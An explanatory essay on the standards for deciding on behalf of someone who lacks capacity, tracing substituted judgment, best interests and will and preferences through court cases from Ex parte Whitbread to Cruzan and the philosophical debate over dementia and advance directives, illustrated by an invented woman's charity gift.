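# Best interests, substituted judgment, and will and preferences: standards for deciding on another person's behalf

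## Deciding for someone who cannot decide: the problem and the three standards

Surrogate decision-making means making a decision for someone who cannot make it. A daughter consents to an operation on her unconscious father, a court-appointed guardian chooses where a man with a severe brain injury will live, and a son with a power of attorney pays his mother's bills. Each of them needs a standard to choose by, and law and medical ethics offer three main ones: substituted judgment (what the person would have chosen), best interests (what is best for the person), and will and preferences (what the person wants and values, as best anyone can interpret it). These often lead to the same choice, but when they conflict, for instance because someone has cared all her life about things that did her no good, the surrogate has to know which to follow. This question is old in estate law and in hospitals,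 and designers of AI agents, software that pays, books or replies for a person, now face a version of it.

### Who needs a surrogate, and for which decisions

Some people clearly cannot decide for themselves, including infants, people who are unconscious, people with severe brain damage or severe cognitive impairment from birth, and people in the advanced stages of dementia (Hawkins and Charland, *Decision-Making Capacity*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008). Capacity is harder to judge in people who have some of the mental abilities of an ordinary adult but lack others. An assessor can wrong such a person by failing to protect her if she cannot really decide, or by taking away her power to run her own life if she can.

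Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time it must be made. Under section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the statute for England and Wales, a person is unable to decide if he cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate his decision by any means. American writers usually work with a slightly different list: choice, understanding, appreciation and reasoning. Appreciation is the least obvious of these. Hawkins and Charland give the example, based on a real case, of an elderly woman with gangrenous feet. She could repeat back that her surgeons wanted to amputate and feared for her life, but she did not believe that this applied to her and went on talking about what she would do once her feet had healed.

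Capacity in this sense is a person's ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Section 2 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* defines a lack of capacity "in relation to a matter" and "at the material time", and it rules out inferring incapacity merely from someone's age or appearance. Some decisions demand more than others. Pope (2023), in lecture slides on advance directives, notes that a patient who cannot handle a complex choice may still be able to choose dinner, or to appoint someone to decide for her. Abilities also vary with time and setting. Medication can leave a patient confused until it wears off, and someone with moderate dementia may follow a conversation at home that she would lose in a strange ward. Doctors once thought of capacity as fixed and general, and some measured it with a short test of orientation (where are you now, count back from 100 in sevens). Most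 now regard that test as too general, because it does not show whether a patient can make the decision she faces.

The abilities come in degrees, but the verdict on each decision is yes or no because, as Hawkins and Charland point out, nobody can "sort of" have the final say. Most assessors also look at how a patient reaches a decision, not whether they approve of it, since otherwise any refusal of medical advice could count as incapacity. A patient who stops dialysis because she finds her life unbearable may still have the capacity to make that decision.

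A finding of incapacity gives the final say to somebody else, but the person's present wishes still matter. Many people without capacity have strong desires, and how well a life goes has a lot to do with what the person cares about, so a surrogate has reason to consider those desires whatever standard she applies. This account comes mainly from medicine, but some areas of law still use the older, general finding of incapacity, and a single ruling can give a guardian control over both a person's finances and their living arrangements.

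### Surrogates and advance directives

A surrogate is a person who decides for someone who lacks capacity. The Uniform Law Commission drafted the *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act (2023)* as a model for American states to adopt. Under the act, a surrogate may be someone whom the patient appointed in a power of attorney, a relative or other close person whom the act authorizes by default, or a guardian with authority over health care. American lawyers call a surrogate whom the patient appointed an "agent".

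An advance directive is a set of instructions that a person gives while she has capacity, to apply if she loses it. It may only name a surrogate, or it may also say what the surrogate should do, in which case people often call it a living will. *Advance Directives* (2022), an opinion in the American Medical Association's code of ethics, allows for oral directives as well as written ones, and for statements of values and goals as well as choices of treatment. The Uniform Law Commission reports a common complaint that directives focus on particular treatments and give surrogates little guidance when something unexpected happens, and its new model form has room for goals and values. The Commission also reports that many Americans have never made a directive.

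### The three standards and the usual order

Under substituted judgment, the surrogate decides as the person would have decided with capacity. The standard rests on respect for autonomy, a person's authority over her own life, so a good substituted judgment may be an unwise decision if the person would have made one. Sim and Wrigley (2026), in *Proxy consent to clinical research participation*, set out the difficulty with this standard. "She would have consented" is a claim about a situation that does not exist. Philosophers usually test such claims by imagining the possible world most like ours in which the missing condition holds, here a world in which she can decide. But several such worlds may be equally like ours, and she may consent in one and refuse in another. The question of what she would have decided can therefore have no single answer, even if the surrogate's knowledge is complete.

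Accounts of substituted judgment also differ on what evidence counts. Sim and Wrigley confine it as far as possible to the person's wishes and intentions. The AMA takes a wider view and directs surrogates to the patient's views about life, how she constructed her life story, and her attitudes to sickness and suffering. Someone who never considered a particular choice may have left no wish about it but plenty of evidence about her values.

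Under best interests, the surrogate follows the principle of beneficence and chooses what is best for the person. In practice, surrogates and courts have tended to ask what a reasonable person would want, and to look for general goods such as comfort, freedom from pain and the recovery of abilities. Agnieszka Jaworska, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, attributes this to habit, because people have mostly used the standard when they knew little about the patient. But what is best can depend on the individual. If one treatment would end a child's dancing and another would not, a surrogate who cares about that child's good has to ask what dancing means to her. If a person's best interests consist only of her preferences, however, Sim and Wrigley observe that the standard has become substituted judgment. People who use the term "best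 interests" may therefore mean quite different things, because versions of the standard differ in how much weight they give the person's own wishes.

The third standard, will and preferences, comes from the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the General Assembly adopted in 2006. Under this standard, decisions follow what the person wants and values, whether or not they have the capacity to decide. If others cannot establish this directly, they must act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences rather than on their own view of what is good for the person.

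American medical ethics ranks the two older standards. The ranking grew out of American court decisions on medical treatment from 1976 onwards, though substituted judgment itself goes back to an English case of 1816 about the estate of a man judged insane. A surrogate first follows the patient's known wishes, above all an advance directive. If none of them fit, the surrogate makes a substituted judgment from what she knows of the patient's values and past decisions. She turns to best interests only if that is impossible, because the patient never had capacity or because nobody knows what the patient cared about. Some writers count known wishes as a separate standard, while Jaworska treats a directive as an aid to substituted judgment, but the order is the same either way. The argument for it is that doctors must respect a competent patient's choice even when they think it bad for her, so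 they should go on respecting it, as far as anyone can reconstruct it, after she loses capacity. Courts developed the order for unconscious patients, who have no present interests that could conflict with their old ones. Jaworska doubts that it suits people with dementia, who often do have such interests.

Substituted judgment, the standard just described, is easy to confuse with substitute decision-making, which is any arrangement in which someone else makes the decision, by whatever standard. A guardian who ignores what a man would have chosen and does what she thinks best for him is engaged in substitute decision-making but is not using substituted judgment. In supported decision-making, by contrast, a person makes or communicates her own decision with help from people she chooses. So a critic who wants to abolish substitute decision-making opposes all deciding for others, including decisions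 based on best interests.

### Ruth's 300 a month

Ruth, an invented example, is a retired teacher with dementia. Her income is 3,000 a month, of which 2,700 goes on care and ordinary expenses. Throughout her adult life she gave 300 a month to a charity, but she no longer knows what the charity is. The 300 could instead pay for a room with a garden. She enjoys gardens, and when she visits one she walks round the beds, touches things and is in a good mood for the afternoon. She never wrote down what should happen to the gift if she fell ill, so someone else has to decide whether the payments continue.

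Ruth's case is awkward because her values and her welfare seem to support different decisions. Values are what a person cares about and stands by, including things that do not benefit her. Welfare, or well-being, is how well her life goes for her. Roger Crisp, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, illustrates the distinction with a gift to a development charity. The gift may be morally good, and good for the people it reaches, but whether it is good for the giver remains an open question. In medicine the difference is often hard to see, because most patients want to get better and getting better is good for them. It is clearer in medical research because, as Sim and Wrigley note, the benefits of a trial normally go to future patients, so a woman who would gladly have taken part may gain nothing by it.

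The size of the gap for Ruth depends on what welfare is, and Crisp sorts the answers into three families. Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. On that view, the garden is clearly better for Ruth, since she feels nothing when the charity receives its money. Giving may have pleased her when she was well, in which case her illness created much of the gap. The standard objection to hedonism comes from Robert Nozick, who imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences she liked for the rest of her life. Many people would refuse to plug in, because they want to do things and not only feel as if they were doing them. If they are right, something could be good for Ruth without her noticing it, though Crisp warns against dismissing hedonism on this example alone.

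Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. If only present desires count, this theory also favors the garden. But that version has trouble with people who briefly want something terrible, and many desire theorists count desires over a whole life, giving priority to those about the shape of the life. Ruth's desire to be someone who gives could well be one of these. Her values and her welfare would then nearly coincide, but making a sacrifice for others would look like a benefit to oneself. This view also assumes that satisfying a desire she has lost contributes to her welfare now, and desire theorists can disagree about that.

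Objective list theories, the third family, list goods such as friendship or knowledge that can benefit a person apart from any pleasure or desire. Whether the gift benefits Ruth then depends on what the list includes. Aristotle thought that virtue is good for the virtuous person, which would put generosity on the list. But he meant virtue that a person acts on, and it is doubtful that Ruth is still acting generously when a surrogate keeps up the payment. Some philosophers add that a listed good benefits a person only if she also enjoys it or wants it, and on that view the gift would not benefit Ruth as she is today. Even agreement on one of these theories would not settle what the surrogate should do. Crisp points out that someone can hold a demanding view of what is good for people and still oppose all interference in their choices. A surrogate could think the garden better for Ruth and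 still think she has no right to stop the gift.

### What a surrogate would ask about her

Capacity comes first, and Ruth may have it for one decision but not the other. She cannot decide about the gift if she cannot retain information about the charity long enough to weigh it, but she may well be able to say which of two rooms she prefers.

A surrogate who follows the American order would look for known wishes and find decades of payments but no instruction. The payments show what Ruth did with her money while she was well, but the surrogate would have to infer from them that Ruth had also decided what others should do with it once she was ill.

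So the surrogate moves to substituted judgment and asks what Ruth would choose if she had capacity. The answer may depend on which Ruth the surrogate imagines. Ruth at sixty, healthy and with no need of a special room, would give the 300, as she did every month. The surrogate could also imagine Ruth with her mind restored for an hour, knowing that she will go back to having dementia, love the garden and never again think of the charity. That Ruth might say that her comfort was never the point, or she might decide that after forty years she has given enough. Friends who knew her well could think carefully about this and still disagree.

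Under best interests, the surrogate asks what is best for Ruth now. If she works through the AMA's list of considerations, which includes quality of life "as experienced by the patient", she will probably take the room. If she uses a version of the standard that gives real weight to Ruth's lifelong values, she also has to weigh the gift against afternoons in a garden, and the name "best interests" does not provide a way to do that.

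Under the will and preferences standard, Ruth's pleasure in the garden is easy to see, but her will is harder to interpret. Jaworska describes people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease who still believe that helping others is good but are too confused to work out how to do it. If Ruth is like them, she still holds the value behind the gift, although its object has gone, and the best interpretation of her will has to include both that value and the garden. If she has lost that conviction too, her surrogate must decide whether a will she held for forty years is still part of her will today. Asking her may not settle it, because she will probably say yes both to a room with a garden and to the idea that people with enough money should help people without. A patient supporter could try to connect the two for her, in short steps and on a good morning, but it is hard to know in advance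 how much she would follow.

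## 1816 to 1990: how courts came to ask what the person would have chosen

Substituted judgment began with a question much like the one about Ruth's 300 a month. In *Ex parte Whitbread* (1816), relatives of Hinde, a wealthy Englishman whom the law classed as a lunatic, asked the Court of Chancery for payments out of his income, though he had no legal duty to support them. Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, decided that the court could do for Hinde what he would probably have done himself. Liacos (1977), in *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz*, traced the doctrine back to this case and described the English court as acting on the motives that would have moved the man himself.

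Eldon needed a ground like this because a gift mainly benefits the person who receives it, and a court that could spend money only for Hinde's own good would have struggled to justify one. He suggested that Hinde benefited too, because a man of property would rather see his family decently provided for than have them disgrace him as beggars. So from the beginning, what the man would have done was mixed up with what was good for him.

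### Why the question suited money

American judges took up the doctrine within a few decades. In *In re Willoughby* (1844), the Chancellor of the New York Court of Chancery reviewed the practice before deciding whether a man's estate should support his stepdaughter. Courts allowed payments to children almost as a matter of course when an estate's income was much larger than the owner and his dependents needed. The Chancellor had required adult children who could earn a living to agree that the money would count against their inheritance. An English court had granted a pension to a servant who had worked for his employer for more than twenty years, because it was satisfied that the employer would have approved.

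The Chancellor awarded Willoughby's stepdaughter nothing because he was not persuaded that Willoughby, if restored to reason, would have chosen to pay for her support. Willoughby's estate faced heavy charges, she probably had some property of her own, and sworn statements indicated that he had never thought he owed her support.

This kind of inquiry suits decisions about money because a person's past gifts and family ties are decent evidence of what he would do next. A mistake also reduces his income but does not endanger his life, and a court can stop the payments if he recovers. Above all, the judges provided for the man's comfort first and considered gifts only from the surplus, so they seldom had to choose between his values and his welfare. The doctrine would easily cover Ruth's gift if she had 300 a month left over after paying for her own comfort. But the 300 could pay for a room with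 a garden, so a Chancery judge might well have said that there was no surplus.

### From estates to bodies

In *Strunk v. Strunk* (1969), a Kentucky court allowed surgeons to take a kidney from a man without capacity and give it to his brother. As Liacos recounts, the judges reasoned that the brothers were so close that both would benefit, so the court could presume the donor would agree. The judges based this presumption on an estimate of his welfare, since he had never been able to hold a view about donating organs.

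The case that made substituted judgment famous concerned someone who had once had capacity. In April 1975, Karen Ann Quinlan, aged 21, stopped breathing for at least two periods of fifteen minutes. Nobody clearly established why. She survived with severe brain damage in a vegetative state, unaware of her surroundings, and her doctors believed that she could not live without a respirator. Her father asked the New Jersey courts for authority to disconnect it. In *In re Quinlan* (1976), Chief Justice Hughes wrote for a unanimous court that her constitutional right of privacy included a right to refuse such treatment. Because she could not exercise that right herself, the court held that the only practical way to preserve it was to let her guardian and family judge whether she would have refused.

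The court asked for very little evidence of what Quinlan would have chosen. She had talked to friends about other people kept alive by machines, but the judges dismissed those conversations as too remote. They relied on her family's best judgment, adding that the overwhelming majority of people would choose the same way in her position. Her doctors and a hospital ethics committee also had to agree that she had no reasonable possibility of regaining awareness. After she came off the respirator, she kept breathing on her own, and according to the University of Virginia School of Law she lived until June 11, 1985.

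### What would Joseph Saikewicz have chosen?

In April 1976, doctors in Massachusetts found that Joseph Saikewicz, who was 67, had an acute and invariably fatal leukemia. He had a profound intellectual disability and had lived in state institutions since 1923. Psychologists put his mental age at about two years and eight months. He communicated by gestures and grunts, and could not tell anyone whether he was in pain. His two sisters, the only relatives officials could find, preferred not to be involved, so the institution asked a court to appoint a guardian who could decide about chemotherapy.

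Chemotherapy offered a 30 to 40 percent chance of remission, which would probably last between two and thirteen months. Saikewicz might have needed intravenous drugs for twelve or twenty-four hours a day, for up to five days, and staff would probably have had to restrain him because he would not have understood what the tubes were for. Without treatment, doctors expected him to die within weeks or months, probably without pain. The trial judge found in favor of chemotherapy that it might lengthen his life and that most people in his situation choose it. The considerations against it were Saikewicz's age, his inability to cooperate, the side effects, the low chance of remission, the certainty of immediate suffering and his likely quality of life afterwards. The judge ordered doctors not to treat the leukemia. The state's highest court upheld the order in July, Saikewicz died in September,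 and Justice Liacos published the court's reasons the following year.

Liacos reasoned that because patients with capacity could refuse chemotherapy, a court that always imposed it on patients without capacity would be treating them as people of lesser worth. But Saikewicz had never had the capacity to make such a choice. Liacos said the court should make the decision Saikewicz would make if he were competent (the courts' word for having capacity), "but taking into account the present and future incompetency of the individual".

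That last condition largely decided the outcome. If the judges had asked only what a competent man of 67 would do, the answer would probably have been chemotherapy. But people who choose chemotherapy know why they are in pain, and hope helps them to bear it. Liacos instead asked how many people would agree to treatment if they were told only that strangers would do something painful to them in an unfamiliar place, perhaps while holding them down, for benefits they could not comprehend. He also refused to count Saikewicz's disability as a reason to let him die, and read the judge's remark about "quality of life" as referring to the pain and confusion that the treatment would cause.

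Critics call the court's question incoherent. A competent Saikewicz would have had language, a different life and opinions about death, and nothing about the real man indicates what those opinions would have been. The judges also had to imagine him as incapacitated again, so that he could fear a treatment he would otherwise have understood. Everything they weighed, from the drugs to the restraints, bears on whether chemotherapy would have been good for him, so on this view, asking what he would have chosen only made the decision look like his own. The guardian whom the court appointed for the proceedings had looked at the same facts and concluded that leaving him untreated "would be in his best interests".

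The best defense is that the imagined man is planning for somebody who will not understand what is happening to him. People who write advance directives do this without contradiction, and so would Ruth if she became competent again for an hour and had to plan for the years after it. John Robertson, a law professor whom Liacos cites, had offered a similar defense in 1976. He argued that when a patient's preferences are unknown, others should act on the preferences that a reasonable, competent person in that patient's situation would have. Even if they guessed wrong, a patient who somehow became competent could still agree that they had treated him fairly, provided they had good reasons for their guess.

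This makes the question coherent, but it also turns it into a question about best interests. Someone who writes an advance directive uses her own values, whereas the imagined Saikewicz has to borrow a reasonable person's, so he picks whatever is best for the real man, seen from the real man's position. This approach does not carry out Saikewicz's choice, because he never made one, but it is still better than asking what most leukemia patients want, and it may have spared him a frightening last few months.

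Unlike the New Jersey court, Liacos wanted a judge to decide, and he wanted treatment to go ahead unless the judge was persuaded that the patient would have refused it. Relman, then editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, objected that this would take decisions away from families and doctors and prolong the suffering of many very ill people. Massachusetts later relaxed the rule on going to court but kept the substituted judgment test. In *Matter of Spring* (1980), the court applied it to a dialysis patient who had never said what he would want, though his wife and son believed he would ask to stop. *Substituted Judgment and Extraordinary Treatment* (2014), guidance from the Committee for Public Counsel Services, the state's public defender agency, says that a Massachusetts judge still may not authorize sterilization or antipsychotic drugs merely because they would be in someone's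 best interests. English judges, by contrast, declined to adopt the American test for medical decisions.

### Storar, Brother Fox and the standard of proof

In 1981, New York's highest court refused to ask what a man who had never had capacity would choose. Judge Wachtler decided two cases in one opinion, and the contrast between the patients strongly influenced the result.

Brother Joseph Fox, an 83-year-old member of a Catholic order, suffered a cardiac arrest during a hernia operation and never regained consciousness. A respirator kept him alive in a vegetative state. His community had formally discussed the Quinlan case in 1976, and Fox had said then that he would want none of this "extraordinary business." He said so again a couple of months before he went into the hospital.

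Wachtler had to decide how strong the proof of such a wish must be. In most civil cases a judge need only find a claim more likely than not. Criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and the District Attorney wanted that standard here because a mistake could kill a patient. Wachtler chose the standard between them, clear and convincing evidence, which rules out evidence that is "loose, equivocal or contradictory". He thought more was at stake than in a dispute over money, but considered the criminal standard inappropriate when the aim was to carry out a person's own instructions. The evidence of Fox's wishes easily met the test, because he had spoken seriously, more than once, about exactly the condition he ended up in. Wachtler saw no need for substituted judgment because Fox had made the decision himself.

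John Storar, 52, had a mental age of about 18 months and terminal bladder cancer. He was losing blood and needed two units every eight to fifteen days. His mother, who visited him almost daily, asked the doctors to stop the transfusions because he plainly disliked them and she wanted him to be comfortable. The lower courts agreed with her. Judge Wachtler disagreed and thought it unrealistic to ask what Storar would want if he were competent, a question one expert witness had compared to asking "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?"

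Wachtler applied the same rule to Storar as to an infant, whose parents may choose among reasonable treatments but may not refuse one that would save the child's life. The transfusions could not cure his cancer, but like food, they kept him from dying of something else in the meantime. They also gave him the energy to feed himself, take walks and run. Wachtler concluded that the transfusions should have continued, though by then both patients had died.

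The two courts reached opposite results for similar men, but the treatments were very different. The transfusions caused some distress but restored most of Storar's ordinary life, while chemotherapy would have taken away Saikewicz's ordinary life for a modest chance of a few more months. A surrogate who considered only each man's welfare could accept both outcomes. Wachtler's approach is harder to defend where a treatment prolongs life but makes it miserable, because the patient has left no instructions and the parent has little authority to refuse.

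### Conroy's three tests

The New Jersey Supreme Court tried to deal with such cases in *In re Conroy* (1985). Claire Conroy was 84 and lived in a nursing home. She had severe and permanent mental impairment, ulcers on her foot and several other illnesses, and she could not swallow enough to stay alive without a feeding tube. Her nephew and guardian asked the court to let doctors remove it. He testified that she had avoided doctors all her life and had once refused to sign herself into a hospital. She died with the tube in place while the case was still in the courts.

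The judges set out three tests, and a surrogate who could meet any one of them could refuse life-sustaining treatment.

| Test | Evidence of the patient's wishes | Balance of pain and benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Clear evidence that she would have refused this treatment in these circumstances | None required |
| Limited-objective | Some trustworthy evidence that she would have refused | She is in unavoidable pain, and the burdens of her life with treatment markedly outweigh the pleasure and satisfaction she still gets from it |
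| Pure-objective | None required | The burdens clearly and markedly outweigh the benefits, and her pain is so severe and persistent that treating her would be inhumane |

The less a surrogate knows about the patient's wishes, the worse the patient's suffering has to be. For the subjective test, the court accepted many kinds of evidence, including living wills, remarks about other people's treatment, religious beliefs and a consistent pattern of past medical decisions. It also admitted that it had been wrong to disregard what Quinlan told her friends. The judges wrote that without adequate proof of what a patient wanted, it would be naive to pretend that the decision rests on her self-determination. The pure-objective test is a strict form of the best-interests standard.

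Conroy's case met none of the tests. Her dislike of doctors was relevant but was not clear evidence that she would have refused the tube, and the medical testimony about her pain was not enough to meet the two objective tests. Justice Handler, who dissented in part, objected that these tests made pain nearly the only thing that counted, though some people would mind total dependence or the loss of all privacy much more. They also made little sense for patients in a vegetative state, who feel no pain, and in 1987 the court stopped applying them to those patients. The court had already limited *Conroy* to nursing-home residents who once had capacity and were likely to die within about a year.

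### Cruzan and the cost of a mistake

Nancy Cruzan was 25 when a car crash in Missouri in January 1983 left her in a vegetative state. She could breathe without a machine but needed a feeding tube. Her parents asked to have it removed. Their main evidence was that Cruzan had told a housemate that, if she were sick or injured, she would not want to go on living unless she could live at least halfway normally. A trial judge agreed, but Missouri's highest court reversed, holding that the parents needed clear and convincing evidence of her wishes and did not have it.

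In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Constitution allows a state to require clear and convincing evidence of a patient's wishes. Chief Justice Rehnquist assumed that a person with capacity has a constitutional right to refuse food and water from a tube. But he held that a state need not let relatives exercise that right based on their own judgment of what the patient would want, since even loving relatives may have reasons of their own. He defended the high standard because a wrongful withdrawal cannot be undone, whereas if a court wrongly keeps a patient alive, new evidence or a new treatment may still turn up.

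To put this argument in numbers, let p be the probability that the patient would have refused treatment, and suppose that wrongly stopping it is k times as bad as wrongly continuing it. The expected harm is then (1 − p) × k from stopping and p from continuing, so a court should allow treatment to stop only when p is greater than k/(k + 1). If the two mistakes are equally bad, p has to exceed one half, which is the ordinary civil standard. If wrongly stopping is three times as bad, p has to exceed three quarters. Courts do not attach a figure to "clear and convincing" evidence, but anyone who requires it is assuming that wrongly stopping treatment is a good deal worse than wrongly continuing it.

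Justice Brennan, in dissent, denied that they were so unequal. If doctors keep a patient alive for years against her wishes, she never gets those years back, and her family's memories of her may be damaged too. He also pointed out that Missouri required no proof that Cruzan would have wanted the tube. The disagreement is partly about k, which depends on the decision at issue. A surrogate who wrongly continues or stops Ruth's gift can change course next month, so there is little reason to require more than the ordinary civil standard of proof from her.

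Cruzan's case went back to the trial court, where former co-workers recalled more things she had said. The state withdrew its opposition, and the judge allowed her parents to have the feeding tube removed. She died on December 26, 1990. The Supreme Court's ruling left each state free to set its own standard of proof.

### Why the standards came in an order

While the courts were disagreeing, the President's Commission for the Study of Ethical Problems in Medicine, a federal advisory body, ranked substituted judgment above best interests in its 1983 report, *Deciding to Forego Life-Sustaining Treatment*. It reasoned that substituted judgment usually serves both self-determination and well-being better. People differ in what makes a life good for them, so a surrogate who follows a patient's own outlook will often serve her better than one who follows a general idea of what patients need. The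 Commission also thought that families and doctors should normally decide, and that courts seldom improved matters.

Legislatures did not follow this order consistently. Whitton and Frolik (2012), in *Surrogate Decision-Making Standards for Guardians*, examined the main guardianship statutes of the fifty states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands, and found no general standard for decisions in 28 of them. Another 18 contained some substituted judgment language, usually alongside best interests, and six mentioned only best interests. They counted generously, including any statute that told a guardian to consider the person's wishes or values.

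Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, philosophers who had both worked for the Commission, gave the fullest argument for the order in *Deciding for Others* (1989). They treated who should decide and what should guide the decision as separate questions. On the second, they kept the usual order, with directives first. A person with capacity cares about what will happen to her later, including how she will die and what becomes of the people and projects she loves. Buchanan and Brock held that some of these interests survive the loss of capacity, much as an interest in the fate of one's property survives death. A surrogate who carries out the patient's wishes serves those interests and extends her self-determination after she can no longer exercise it.

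Buchanan and Brock did not think an old instruction deserves quite the same deference as a present refusal. Treatments may have improved since the person wrote it, or her interests may have changed in ways she did not foresee. Doctors and relatives will also argue with a patient who refuses treatment today and make sure she means it, but they may not have done so when she filled in a form years ago. Substituted judgment deserves less deference still, since it depends on what the surrogate knows, and researchers later measured how often surrogates are wrong about what the patient would choose. For people who never had capacity, Buchanan and Brock rejected substituted judgment and used best interests, so they would have asked whether chemotherapy was good for Saikewicz.

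Their argument is strongest for permanently unconscious patients like Quinlan and Cruzan, who lose nothing when others follow their earlier wishes. Ruth is conscious and would go without the garden if her surrogate continued the gift.

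## 1986 to 2020: dementia and the conflict between past values and present welfare

In discussing this conflict, philosophers most often turn to Margo, a 55-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease. Andrew Firlik met her while he was a medical student and wrote about her in 1991. According to *The Principle of Determining Authenticity*, Margo painted the same picture every day, read a mystery novel in a seemingly random order and did not seem able to remember people's names. *Losing persons*, a paper on pastoral care, quotes Firlik's description of her as "undeniably one of the happiest people I have known".

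In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin added an invented detail to Margo's case: when she had full capacity, she signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious disease if she ever developed Alzheimer's. If she now caught pneumonia, and antibiotics would let her go back to her painting, would the document bind her carers? *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients' values and preferences* recounts that Dworkin also considered a harsher version, in which Margo had asked doctors to kill her.

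### Why Dworkin thought the earlier wish should win

Dworkin argued that both Margo's autonomy and her welfare favor following the document. He set out the argument from autonomy in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986):

1. People with capacity may make choices that they know are bad for them. They may smoke, or give up a treatment so that someone else can have it. So the reason to respect their choices cannot only be that people know best what is good for them.
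2. A better reason is that choosing allows people to shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. Dworkin called this the integrity view of autonomy.
3. To shape her life, a person has to be able to see a decision as part of that life as a whole. People with serious dementia have lost this ability, so their present choices lack the authority of autonomous ones.
4. How a life ends is part of its shape. A person with capacity can therefore decide in advance how others should treat her if she develops dementia. Dworkin called this precedent autonomy.
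5. Only a new decision, made with the same ability, can cancel the old one. Margo can no longer make such a decision, so the document stands.

The argument from welfare comes from *Life's Dominion*, and both Graham (2020), in *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury*, and Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, reconstruct it:

6. People have experiential interests, which are interests in having enjoyable experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. They also have critical interests, which are interests in the things that they believe make a life good, such as friendship, achievement or living up to an ideal.
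7. Events can serve or damage a person's critical interests without her knowing it, and these interests matter more to how well her life goes.
8. Margo still has critical interests, because her years with dementia are part of her life. But she can no longer form a view about them, so her carers must rely on the view she held when she could.
9. She thought that a long period of dementia would make her life as a whole worse. It is therefore better for her if her carers follow the document, even though she loses many happy afternoons.

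Step 3 uses an unusually demanding idea of capacity. Dworkin accepted that a person's ability to understand a decision varies from one decision to the next, but he thought autonomy depends on a general ability to run one's life by a coherent set of values. Someone with mild dementia still has this general ability if her choices are fairly stable and fairly continuous with her earlier life.

Dworkin defended step 5 with the example of a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood transfusions. If the man loses his nerve and pleads for blood, doctors should give it to him, even if they are confident he will be appalled tomorrow. But suppose the accident that made him need blood also left him temporarily deranged, and he asks for it in that state. Dworkin thought that doctors who gave him blood would then violate his autonomy. The man would regret the transfusion in both cases, so his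 regret cannot explain the difference. Dworkin concluded that the refusal still stood in the second case because the man was unable to change his mind while deranged.

This shows that loss of capacity matters, but Margo also differs from the deranged man because he will recover and have to live with what his doctors did. She will never recover and be appalled that somebody gave her antibiotics. Dworkin needed the example of a Witness who stays deranged, and contented, for the rest of his life. Many people who agree that doctors should withhold blood from the first man would hesitate to withhold it from this one.

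Dworkin admitted that his argument had "austere consequences". It implied that if a woman with dementia pleads for treatment she once refused in writing, her right to autonomy requires her carers to deny it. He allowed that they might be unable to do this, or might have other good reasons not to, but insisted that they would then be acting against her autonomy.

Dworkin also limited the argument to people who have actually made a decision about the circumstances they are now in. A surrogate cannot construct such a decision from a person's habits, because the point of autonomy is that people shape their own lives. Most people with dementia have made no such decision, and for them he treated what they would have chosen as evidence about their best interests. So although he is the best-known defender of advance directives, he rejected the usual reason for substituted judgment, that it respects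 the patient's autonomy.

### Dresser's objections

Rebecca Dresser, an American legal scholar, had defended nearly the opposite view in 1986 and answered Dworkin directly in 1995. In a passage that Franklin-Hall quotes, she argued that a patient's interests depend on her current physical and mental capacities. Dignity and privacy are important to most adults, but Dresser called it "nonsense" to claim that they affect the welfare of many patients with severe impairments. On her view, a surrogate should find out what the patient can still enjoy or suffer, and Margo should get the antibiotics because she enjoys her life.

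Dresser also pointed out that people can be wrong about what living with dementia will be like. Someone who has watched a parent deteriorate may expect only misery and never imagine being as cheerful as Margo. Graham adds that the decisions people record in directives are often uninformed. These are good reasons to read a directive skeptically, but they do not defeat Dworkin's principle, because some people know a great deal about dementia, for example from thirty years of nursing patients who have it, and still decide that they do not want to live with it.

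Her other objection concerns personal identity. On some theories, a person continues to exist only while enough psychological connections, such as memories and character traits, link her to her earlier self. Severe dementia could then end one person's existence and leave another person in the same body. If so, the woman who signed the document would have no more right to refuse antibiotics for Margo than a neighbor would. *Navigating Dementia and Delirium*, which traces the problem to Derek Parfit's work on identity, calls this seemingly the most challenging argument against directives in dementia. Dworkin rejected these theories but conceded that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if they were true.

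Few people could accept everything that follows from this objection. If dementia replaces one person with another, a man who visits his wife in a nursing home is a widower visiting a stranger, and it is unclear why the stranger may live on his wife's savings. The objection also covers too few cases, since, as Franklin-Hall notes, people can lose one of their values while keeping so much of their memory and personality that nobody would doubt who they are.

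Dresser's view does not depend on the identity objection, however. She can accept that Margo is the same woman and hold that her old values no longer bear on her welfare. Franklin-Hall describes an invented patient, Mr. Amato, who walks half-undressed around his care home. He used to think privacy and propriety essential to a dignified life, but now he does not mind. His children are upset, but on Dresser's view he has lost nothing. In 2014 the philosopher Jennifer Hawkins defended a careful version of this idea. She argued that something can directly benefit a person at a given time only if she responds positively to it then, or would if she knew about it, and can directly harm her only if she responds negatively, or would if she knew. On this account, a man whose friends mock him behind his back can be worse off even if he never finds out, because he would mind if he knew. Mr. Amato knows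 that he is half-undressed and does not mind, so it does not directly harm him.

### Jaworska and the ability to value

Agnieszka Jaworska accepted much of Dworkin's framework but thought he had underestimated people with dementia. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska (1999) disputed his claim that they can no longer generate critical interests and challenged the main premise of his argument from autonomy. On her account, a person values something if they think it would be a mistake to stop caring about it and can give some reason why it is good. They will typically feel proud when they live up to it and ashamed when they do not. Valuing something in this way does not require a view of one's life as a whole, and many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's can do it. Jaworska thought others should treat them like anyone else whose values have changed and follow their current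 values.

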